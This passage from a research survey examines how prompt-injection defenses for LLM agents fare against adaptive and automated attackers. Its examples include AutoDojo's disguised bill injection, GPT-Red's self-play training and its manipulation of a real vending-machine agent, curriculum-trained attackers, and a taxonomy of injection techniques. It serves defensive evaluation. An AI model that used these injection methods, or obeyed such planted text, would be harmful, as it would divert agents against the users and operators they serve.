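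Their study covers twelve defenses and describes every attack as the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it worked, selects the most promising attempts, and updates the method for the next round. The human contestants follow this loop by hand, while the search and the reinforcement learning attacker automate it. The search uses a language model to rewrite earlier messages and keeps good ones of different lengths and styles to avoid settling on one idea too early. A fourth kind of attacker uses gradients to calculate which replacements for pieces of the text are most likely to produce the unwanted answer, then tests them and keeps the best.

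For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They used the gradient method, which they found unreliable on text, on only one defense.

The defenses fall into four classes. *Prompting* defenses add text to what the model reads. For example, Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. *Training* defenses change the model's parameters using examples of attacks. *Filters* are separate classifiers that look for malicious text. *Secret-knowledge* defenses, such as MELON, depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know.

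The table shows how seven defenses that can be added to any model performed when Nasr and colleagues tested them on a sample of AgentDojo cases. In each pair, the first figure is the ASR of a fixed AgentDojo template. The second is the share of cases in which the search found a working message within 800 tries.

| Class | Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| | None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
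| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

A 0% attack success rate on a fixed test can be weak evidence of robustness. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so its success rate was also 0% with every defense added. The search still broke the undefended model in three quarters of the cases.

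Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are the paper's most quoted examples, with an attack success rate of about 1% under the template and above 95% under the search. The low figure depends on the model and comes from testing Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which was already trained to resist injections. The search reached 99% there. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template worked in 28% of cases with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even the fixed test would have shown that Spotlighting did almost nothing on that model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defense, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting, so both defenses may have helped somewhat.

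Some of the increase comes from trying more often rather than from adaptation, since the template gets one try per case and the search gets up to 800. However, the search usually needed few tries when it succeeded, with a median of 14 against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The training defenses did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96%. The reinforcement learning attacker succeeded in every test of StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions in data. It also reached 100% against the jailbreak defense Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, a prompting defense that adds automatically optimized text to block jailbreaks, and the gradient method succeeded in 96%.

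The last of the twelve, Data Sentinel, prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text being checked. If the model does not repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks in its original tests. The reinforcement learning attacker evaded the detector by redefining the terms of the user's task instead of replacing it. The target model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

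### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people took part. Together, the contestants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

The search also attempted 29 combinations of case, model and defense from the contest. It broke 69% of them, while the contestants together broke all of them. This comparison favours the contestants, because it sets hundreds of people against a single run of the search. Only three contestants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

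Most attempts failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 0.4% of attempts succeeded with MELON and 11.1% without it. MELON made the agent much harder to attack in that challenge, but it did not keep a determined group out. Attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Each comparison covers only one pairing of a user task with an injection task.

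### Objections to the results

Few real attackers have the skills or resources of Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their reinforcement learning attack also required training a language model, but their search was less demanding. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries, and they noticed no completely new strategy in it. Other groups have found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, using different attackers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that, in tests on a small open model, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against fixed attacks but had attack success rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive ones. Attacks from Ma and colleagues' automated benchmark also regained some success against most defenses that had suppressed a fixed attack.

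AI agents can now supply part of the expertise as well. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could study existing attack programs and run experiments designed new algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones. These algorithms need full access to a model, so they are most useful against models that anyone can download. The result weakens the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that people must always design adaptive attacks by hand, but not their argument against relying on any one program, because defenders can fit a defense to a published program just as they can to a published list.

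Another objection is that the attackers had more access to some defenses than to others. Against filters, the search received the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might never see. An attacker can read the scores of an openly available filter by running a private copy, so this objection matters most for Google's Model Armor, which is proprietary. Each result is therefore evidence against a defense only under the access that Nasr and colleagues assumed.

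The results also can't be used to rank the defenses, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, because they used different benchmarks and attacks for different defenses. Even within the table, the Protect AI figures leave out some injection tasks because the filter removed the secret that the attacker was supposed to steal. The search also varies a lot from run to run, so PIGuard's 71% may reflect either a better filter than PromptGuard or a less lucky search. These limitations matter to anyone choosing between products, but a designer who reported near-zero attack success still has to explain a 90% success rate, however the other defenses performed.

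### What a failed attack can show

A claim of robustness covers every attack that the threat model allows, so one reliable attack refutes it, while a failed attack shows only that the particular attack doesn't work. Apparent successes also need checking, because an automated attacker may exploit the scoring. In the tests of StruQ, the attacking model earned a high score by repeating a string many times, but this happened because language models tend to echo repeated text and was not evidence about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

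An attack can also fail because of its implementation. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues compared different implementations of the same attacks on image classifiers. They scored each one by how closely it matched the best results from all the attacks combined. The self-adjusting form of PGD used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. An evaluator using the second library could easily conclude that a defense was strong when the attack was weak.

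Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack on an image classifier is not working properly:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker without access to the gradient does better than one with it.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.
- The attack still fails sometimes when there is no limit on the perturbation at all.

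If none of these signs appears, and more computing power makes little difference, a failed attack is better evidence that the defense is robust. After breaking a defense that used one detector per class, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps and restarted the attack ten times. Accuracy fell by only one more point, and they concluded that their accuracy figure was probably close to the true one, though they still called this an empirical judgment. A mathematical proof can establish robustness for some image classifiers, but it requires precise definitions of the allowed inputs and of failure. Rando and colleagues see little hope of either for harmful text.

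### Defenses that restrict what an agent can do

Some defenses for agents do not depend on the model recognizing an attack. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent chooses its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted content. *Learning to Inject* (2026) explains that an injection then cannot change which actions the agent takes, although the agent loses some flexibility. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the cases they selected. That guarantee comes from how the software works, so it is stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks.

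Ordinary code outside the model can protect a secret in a similar way. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds against nine defense configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was application code that checked each response before the user received it, and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

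These guarantees do not cover every attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that controlling actions does not stop an injection meant only to make a summary misleading. Some tasks also require the agent to act on what it reads. If a user asks an agent to add an emailed meeting request to the calendar, the email has to influence the action. An attacker may also be able to reach the goal using only actions that the rules permit.

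Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a security startup that builds its own product on this approach, tested Progent, a defense that checks every tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes those rules and can loosen them after reading a tool's results. The researchers designed an adaptive attack to persuade that model that the injected action was a routine step the user had already approved, and ran it on a small open model in three of AgentDojo's workplaces. The average attack success rate was 25.8% with no defense, 4.2% with Progent under a standard template, and 2.6% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

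The fall from 4.2% to 2.6% casts doubt on the attack, because an attacker who knows the defense could always have used the standard template and done no worse. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the softer wording aimed at the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey, and they accept that the low figure may reflect a weak attack. The office workplace had an ASR of 0% even without Progent, so results there could not show whether the defense worked.

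A more demanding test would target what the restrictions still allow. Narisetty and colleagues propose an attack that uses only permitted actions. Nasr and colleagues suggest choosing cases in which the agent cannot plan every step in advance, because the right next step depends partly on what it reads.

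## Benchmarks that generate their own attacks

Adapting an attack to every new defense takes expert time, and two experts will rarely write the same attack. A benchmark can automate much of this work by including an attack generator, a program that writes new attacks for each system it tests. The tasks, attacker's goals, checkers and generator's budget stay the same for every system, but the attack text differs. AutoAttack similarly computes new perturbations for each image classifier. Generators for agents usually have a language model write the injections and revise the ones that fail.

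Generating attacks automatically also requires an automatic way to check whether they worked. According to *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), indirect injections were difficult for earlier automated methods because no single grader covered the variety of goals an attacker might have. AgentDojo avoids this difficulty by giving each injection task its own checker.

### How AutoDojo writes an injection

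AutoDojo, the program by Ma and colleagues, adds an attack generator to AgentDojo and to AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with tasks in online shopping, software projects and daily life. It works on one target at a time. Each target pairs a place where the attacker can write, such as a bill, with an injection task, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

The search begins with *seeds*, which are injections from existing attacks. Ma and colleagues used AgentDojo's built-in template and the output of two published attack programs. AutoDojo tries the seeds on the defended agent and ranks them by how often they succeed. It then repeats three steps:

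1. *Diagnosis.* A language model reads the five best injections so far and their scores. It doesn't know which defense is running, so it guesses the general type from what has worked and recommends a change.
2. *Generation.* The model writes one new injection by revising a leading one, combining two, or trying a style it has not used yet. If the same approach has stalled, it must switch to another.
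3. *Scoring.* AutoDojo plants the new injection, runs the agent and adds the result to the ranking.

After six rounds, AutoDojo returns the best injection it has written. The score of an injection $x$ is a count:

$$S_C(x)=\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{the agent performs } g \text{ in case } c \text{ after reading } x\bigr]$$

Here $g$ is the injection task and $C$ is a set of user requests that all lead the agent to read the same content. Each term in the sum is 1 if the attack works for that request and 0 if it doesn't. If ten requests involve the same bill and the injection diverts the payment in three of them, the score is 3. Counting over several requests helps the search because a single success could be luck.

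In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent protected by PIGuard to pay a bill. AgentDojo's template addresses the AI directly and gives it orders, and PIGuard deletes nearly all of it. The injection found by AutoDojo's search looks like part of the bill, with a small fee and the attacker's account number in the payment details. Nothing in it reads as a command, so PIGuard lets it through and the agent pays the attacker. Such attacks tend to work best when the user lets the document determine the details of an action or which action to take.

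### Ten defenses under fixed and generated attacks

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on agents built on five models. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites. The researchers left out the office suite because its long documents often kept agents from completing either the user's task or the attacker's.

Several of the defenses are new here. Reminder puts a warning in front of every tool result. DataFilter is a language model that removes injected instructions from tool results. DRIFT plans the agent's tool calls in advance and has a language model check whether each action follows the plan. CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request alone, while a second model, which cannot call tools, reads the untrusted content. ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive value, such as an account number, came from untrusted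 content rather than from the user.

| Defense | Type | Utility without attack | ASR, fixed template | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Prompting | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
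| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Restricts actions | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Restricts actions | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | Restricts actions | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

AutoDojo shows a clear difference between PIGuard and CaMeL, which would have scored the same under the template. DataFilter's ASR nearly triples under AutoDojo, and DRIFT's more than doubles. Ma and colleagues link DRIFT's increase to its use of a language model to judge suspicious instructions while the agent runs. An attacker can try to persuade that model, much as they would try to get past a filter.

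CaMeL, ROPE and Progent resisted attacks best. CaMeL's attack success rate was at most 1.8% on any of the five models, but on GPT-4o-mini it reduced the agent's utility by more than half. ROPE and Progent reduced it much less, though on AgentDyn, agents with Progent completed fewer than 7% of ordinary tasks. ROPE kept GPT-4o-mini's utility at 43.3%, compared with 46.7% without a defense, and limited AutoDojo's success rate to 2.9%. ROPE comes from a team that includes several of AutoDojo's designers, so an outside test of it would be useful.

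In several rows, AutoDojo does worse than the template it started from. The gap is wider on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the template's ASR was 50.4% and AutoDojo's was 34.7%. This happens because Ma and colleagues wanted to measure what new text adds, so they let AutoDojo report only injections it has written itself, even if a seed did better. An agent without an effective defense often obeys a blunt command, and AutoDojo's subtler wording can work less well on it. A real attacker could use whichever injection works better.

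The drop for Progent, from 8.2% to 7.7%, is only two cases out of 389, and Ma and colleagues ran each test once. They also used a cheaper model to write Progent's rules and check DRIFT's plans during the search, then switched to GPT-4o for the final test. An attacker who practised on the final configuration might do better against both defences.

Results also depend on the target model. AutoDojo's attack success rate against PIGuard was 10.5% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. But AutoDojo reached only 1.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, so the 0.8% figure is very weak evidence about PIGuard.

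### Automated tests of Gemini

Developers can also run generators on their own models before release. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google DeepMind that continuously attacks past, current and future versions of Gemini. In one scenario, an attacker emails a user who regularly asks Gemini to summarize unread messages. The email is meant to make Gemini send the user's private information to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know this information or the user's earlier conversation, so the generator optimizes one injection over many invented conversations and secrets. The final measure is how often that injection works on cases outside this set.

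Shi and colleagues explain that they could not simply reuse generators built for jailbreaks, because a model that refuses every harmful request may still obey an injected instruction to forward an email, which is a legitimate request. They also found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, so each new version needs its own test. Training on attacks made Gemini more resistant without a noticeable loss on other tasks, but they don't consider such training sufficient on its own. All these tests attack the model without the additional safeguards in Google's products.

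A generator can also write the user's requests in a test. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich et al., 2026) tests an agent whose data may already contain injections. It writes ordinary-looking requests and revises them until the agent retrieves and reveals the planted text. Unlike an attack success rate, the results show a developer which tools and data sources let injections in.

### Training an attacker against its defenders

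AutoDojo's search changes the examples its language model reads but leaves the model itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model, making it more likely to write the kind of text that has worked, and the model can then apply what it has learned to new cases. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using this method to test the company's browser agent. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' *GPT-Red* (July 2026) presented a much larger attacker of the same name. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and training it took about as much computing power as OpenAI had recently used for the reinforcement learning stage of a main GPT-5 model.

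GPT-Red trained by self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn at the same time. A typical round with an indirect injection goes as follows:

1. The training program picks an ordinary agent task, a defender model, a goal for the attacker and one place the attacker may edit, such as an email or a search result.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it.
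3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker could not reach.
4. The defender carries on with its task, with the final attack in place.
5. The program updates both models according to their rewards.

GPT-Red earns a reward if its final attack is valid and achieves the goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and completes its original task. If it resists the attack but fails the task, neither side earns a reward, so the defender gains nothing by refusing to work.

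As the defenders learn to resist one method, GPT-Red has to find another. In a smaller experiment, later versions of the attacker were better against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new, which suggests they had not specialized in beating the latest one. Training against many different defenders also kept the attacker from relying on a few techniques.

The method relies heavily on querying the defender. Wallace and colleagues gave an ordinary language model a fixed number of queries to a defender. The model succeeded more often when it could revise one attack after each reply than when it used the same number of queries on unrelated attempts.

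### GPT-Red's results

Wallace and colleagues recreated scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which GPT-Red had not trained on, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. Training accounts for only part of this gap. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did much better once it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

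They then tried GPT-Red on a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a close simulation to practise on. It got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Few outsiders would have such a close simulation, but the test shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on the real system.

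OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in that family, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. In the recreated Arena, GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. These are large improvements over earlier models, but they may partly reflect a close fit to this one attacker.

To guard against this, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks, tested it on the stronger half, and kept all agentic coding tasks out of the training. On these and other held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the test, although grading errors lower those figures somewhat. It also resisted all the human-written attacks in the Arena's 2025 dataset, but those are a fixed set written for earlier models. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks,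 multi-message attacks and attacks hidden in images, so it is a weaker test of resistance to them.

### When every attack fails

OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, so outsiders have to build their own attackers. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download. They wanted to train it against two other members of the GPT-5.6 family, Luna and the more robust Terra, but training could not begin because every attack failed.

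Their training method, PISmith, has the attacker write a group of $K$ injections for the same case. It then makes the successful ones more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all $K$ fail, or all succeed, the group gives the attacker nothing to compare. When each injection succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of a useful group is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

The middle term is the chance that all fail, and the last is the chance that all succeed. With groups of ten, an attacker that succeeds once in fifty tries gets a useful group about 18% of the time. If it succeeds once in ten thousand tries, the rate falls to 0.1%, and almost all of the training is wasted.

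Yin and colleagues solved this with a curriculum of increasingly hard targets. The attacker trains on one model until it can occasionally beat the next, then moves on to that one. They trained the attacker on AgentDyn's software project cases and tested it on the whole benchmark, with ten injections per case. The table gives ASR@10, the share of cases in which at least one of the ten injections worked.

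| Models the attacker trained against, in order | Tested on Luna | Tested on Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model it was tested on | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | |
| GPT-5 Nano, Luna | 87.5% | |
| GPT-5 Nano, Terra | | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

The choice of intermediate models accounted for most of the difference. After training on GPT-4o-mini, the attacker wrote orders in capital letters cancelling the user's task, a pattern that robust models are trained to reject. After training on GPT-5 Nano, it kept the user's task and presented the attacker's action as a required first step. Later versions dropped the threats and described the new procedure.

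The final attacker also worked on models it had never trained against. Its ASR@10 was 95.4% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, 47.3% on GPT-6 Luna and 21.8% on Gemini 3.6 Flash. AgentDyn's fixed attack never worked on any of the three. On GPT-5.6 Sol, which was too expensive to train against, 2.9% of single attempts succeeded and ASR@10 was 7.3%. OpenAI's figure of 0.05% for Sol covers direct injections, so it doesn't conflict with these results, but it doesn't measure Sol's resistance to prompt injection in general. Before the attacker trained against Terra, its ASR@10 on the training cases was only 6.1%, so training against Sol might raise the 7.3% considerably.

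The test favours the attacker, which receives the user's request before writing each injection and had trained on almost a third of the test cases. On Terra, its ASR@10 was 58.3% on the software cases it had trained on, 45.0% on daily-life cases and 31.7% on shopping cases.

### How far the score depends on the generator

A tester who trained PISmith directly against Luna would have reported an attack success rate of 0% under an adaptive attack. RL-Hammer, another published method, also scored 0%. But when PISmith's attacker trained on GPT-5 Nano first, it broke 87.5% of the same cases against the same target, so the whole difference came from the generator. The main weakness of these benchmarks is that a poor generator makes a system look robust, just as an outdated list of attacks does.

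*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, by Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, measures this dependence more directly. They adapted a search called TAP, in which one language model writes several versions of an injection and another rates the agent's response to each. The search then continues from the highest-rated versions. They ran it on 80 AgentDojo cases with GPT-5 Mini writing the injections, then with GPT-5, and changed nothing else.

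| Target | Injection has to work for | ASR, GPT-5 Mini as attacker | ASR, GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | One case | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Many cases | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | One case | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | Many cases | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The stronger attacker mattered most when one injection had to work for many cases. AutoDojo also requires this, but Ma and colleagues found much less variation between attackers. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's ASR was 28.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the injections, 26.2% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 24.9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AutoDojo starts from working attacks, which may help a weaker attacker. These results come from one fairly weak target, so the choice of attacker could still matter on a harder one.

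A generator can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target. Models with safety training sometimes refuse to write attacks. In Hofer and colleagues' tests with GPT-5 Mini, about 47% of the unsuccessful searches ended with an empty injection or a refusal. Changes to the instructions and scoring reduced this to 23%. Some injections included a warning to the target that they were malicious. The rating model was also unreliable, and its predictions of success against Qwen3-4B were right only 52.3% of the time. Its errors do not inflate the final score, which AgentDojo's checkers decide, but they can steer the search towards attacks that don't work.

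More access to the target does not guarantee a stronger generator. Hofer and colleagues compared TAP with GCG, a gradient method that needs the model's parameters. On Qwen3-4B, TAP reached 45.2% without the parameters, while GCG reached 24.1%. In a smaller test, replacing the gradient with random guesses worked about as well. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable on text.

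Hofer and colleagues also concluded that attacks developed on small open models do not transfer to the strongest closed ones. When they reused attack text that GCG had produced on Qwen3-4B, the ASR was below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yin and colleagues' results narrow that conclusion. They reused a trained attacker, which writes new text for every case and had already been trained against a strong model. The ability to write attacks may therefore transfer well even if finished attack text does not.

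Checking that the generator can break at least one target would catch refusals and programming errors, but it doesn't establish that the generator is strong enough for a harder target. PISmith succeeded in 95% of single attempts against GPT-5 Nano on an earlier benchmark but scored zero on Luna. Testers can also run a second generator of a different kind, count the seeds as well as the new injections, and state which model wrote the attacks.

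Running a failed generator for longer may add little. Yin and colleagues' attacker made 1,800 attempts on Terra before it was trained on Luna, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker's success rate was below about one in 600, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the attacker as it was before the training. After training on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts on the same cases, about eleven times the limit, though Terra had not changed.

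## How many kinds of attack a test covers

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how often attacks on a system succeed, but not how many different kinds of attack succeed. An attacker with one reliable trick can reach a high ASR by repeating it in every case. A developer who then blocks that trick has learned little about whether other tricks would work. If a test leaves out a kind of attack, its ASR cannot reveal a weakness to it.

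### The weakest class

Adaptive testing asks how hard an attacker tried. Coverage asks which kinds of attack they tried. In their paper on AutoPI, Damianakis and Psounis express the risk of leaving one out as an inequality. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of all attack classes and $S$ the classes that a test includes. The survival rate $R_c(f)$ is the share of cases in which system $f$ withstands the best attacker who may use only class $c$. Then

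$$\min_{c\in S}R_c(f)\;\geq\;\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}R_c(f)$$

The left side is the worst result among the classes tested, and the right side is the worst among all classes. Adding a class to the test can lower the left side but never raise it. The two sides are equal only if the test includes a class that gives the worst result overall.

Suppose an agent faces three classes of attack in each of 100 cases. It survives plain commands in 95 cases, fake tool results in 90 and fictional stories in 40. A tester who tries only commands and fake tool results reports a worst-class survival rate of 90%, but the true rate across all three classes is 40%. If the tester gives the two tested classes equal weight, the average attack success rate (ASR) is 7.5%. That average would stay the same whether the developer fixed the agent's weakness to stories or made it worse.

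Even 40% overstates the agent's robustness, because a real attacker can switch attack classes from case to case. An attacker using all three would break between 60 and 75 of the 100 cases, depending on how much the cases broken by each class overlap.

An adaptive attacker free to choose its methods does not necessarily find the kind of attack that works best against a model. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker could use only turn injection, which imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in 36%, so the general attacker could have done better by using turn injection every time.

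### Filling a grid

One way to make a search cover many kinds of attack is to give each kind its own place in an archive. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, did this for jailbreaks. Their archive is a grid with ten risk categories along one side, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten attack styles along the other, such as role play or misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats four steps:

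1. The program picks a prompt from the archive at random and chooses a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style. The program discards rewrites that are too close to the original wording.
3. The target model answers the new prompt.
4. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that drew the more unsafe answer keeps the place.

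Moving prompts between cells is useful because a trick that works for one risk may need only small changes to work for another. The search did worse when Samvelyan and colleagues confined each rewrite to its own cell or ignored earlier prompts altogether. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against two Llama models of the time. This attack success rate covers only the prompts that survived selection, so it doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeded.

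Rainbow Teaming is open-ended in that it has no fixed list of prompts to get through. Its judge compares two answers instead of scoring one on a fixed scale, so a better prompt can always replace the current one. But the search can't add to its ten attack styles. *Rainbow Teaming* notes that the predefined features determine both the size of the archive and the kinds of diversity the search pursues. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell, which yields more attacks but keeps the same two axes. Rainbow Teaming therefore only partly meets this report's definition of an open-ended suite, because every new prompt it produces falls within the predefined kinds.

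The search also labels each prompt with the cell it was written for, without using a classifier to confirm that the label fits. One of the two final evaluations counted an attack only if the target's answer violated the assigned risk category, but that doesn't test the attack style. A prompt meant to use role play might instead appeal to authority and still fill the role-play cell.

### A taxonomy of prompt injections

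Prompt injection had no agreed set of categories to build such a grid from. Existing schemes sorted attacks by the attacker's goal, the channel or the method of search, and often mixed these. PIAtlas, a taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present in *SoK*, sorts attacks only by how the attacker's text is constructed. To derive its classes, they held the attacker's request fixed and identified six other parts of the text that an attacker could change to make the model comply.

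| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Cancelling earlier orders | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Faking a tool result | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is | Encoding the request | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming to be the user's boss | 7 | 32 |
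| Scenario framing | The situation | Setting the request in a story | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forbidding a refusal | 3 | 18 |

With one addition from AutoPI, the published list has 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Each label applies to a stretch of text, so one injection can have several. For example, a message that claims to come from the user's boss and forbids a refusal belongs to two classes. In a sample of benchmark attacks, the median template combined two classes and three techniques.

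The designers call the number of classes, six, a heuristic and give rules for changing it. A new class must work through a part of the text that no existing class covers, must not fit as a technique within an existing class, must appear in at least three independent sources, and must require a different kind of defense. Two classes should merge if models turn out to process the parts of the text they cover in a single decision.

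### AutoPI's search and results

AutoPI uses this taxonomy as a search plan. For each AgentDojo case, it first tries the benchmark's own fixed template. It then *explores* by asking a language model to write one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, tailored to that user's request and that attacker's goal. Finally, it *exploits* the failures. For each one, the same model reads what the agent did, explains why the injection failed, and writes up to three new versions in the same style. The search stops at the first success and makes at most $1+132\times 4=529$ attempts per case.

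Damianakis and Psounis measured technique coverage, the share of the listed techniques that produced at least one success. They compared AutoPI with AutoDojo, with the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained on increasingly robust models, and with PIMiner, which builds a library of attack strategies before the test. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. The last two columns of the table, explained below, are based on a sample of 98 successful injections from each attacker.

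| Attacker | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Techniques in 98 successes | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 31 | 78 | 22.9 | 0.47 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 20.4 | 0.45 |
| Yin and colleagues' attacker | 21 | 38 | 16.5 | 0.32 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 | 18.9 | 0.26 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template only | 20 | 35 | 14.9 | 0.41 |
| AgentDojo's template | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.00 |

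Yin and colleagues' attacker broke about twice as many cases as AutoPI's full search, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI's own results show the same trade-off between success rate and variety. With 529 attempts per case, rewriting only AgentDojo's template broke 67.0% of cases using 20 techniques, while the full search broke 42.9% using 31. The template is a strong starting point, and nearly all the successful rewrites kept at least one of its techniques.

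Technique coverage counts the techniques that succeeded, whereas the inequality is about which classes the tester tried. AutoPI had all 132 sub-techniques on its list, and 54 of them never appeared in a successful injection. That doesn't show that Qwen3.6-35B resists those 54. AutoPI tried each one at most four times per case, far less than the best attacker assumed in the inequality could do, and many came late in a search that often stopped before reaching them. Low coverage, like a low ASR, can mean a robust target or a weak attacker.

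### Is the comparison circular?

AutoPI writes its attacks from PIAtlas, and its designers also use PIAtlas to score all the attackers. A high score for AutoPI might only mean that it followed that list. Damianakis and Psounis took several steps to check this.

Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text without regard to what the attacker had meant to write and without knowing which program had produced it. A technique counted if at least two of the three calls found it. Of the successful injections from AutoPI's sweep, 73% contained the sub-technique that AutoPI had specified. The rest did not, which suggests that labels assigned in advance, as in Rainbow Teaming, can be unreliable when the categories are this fine.

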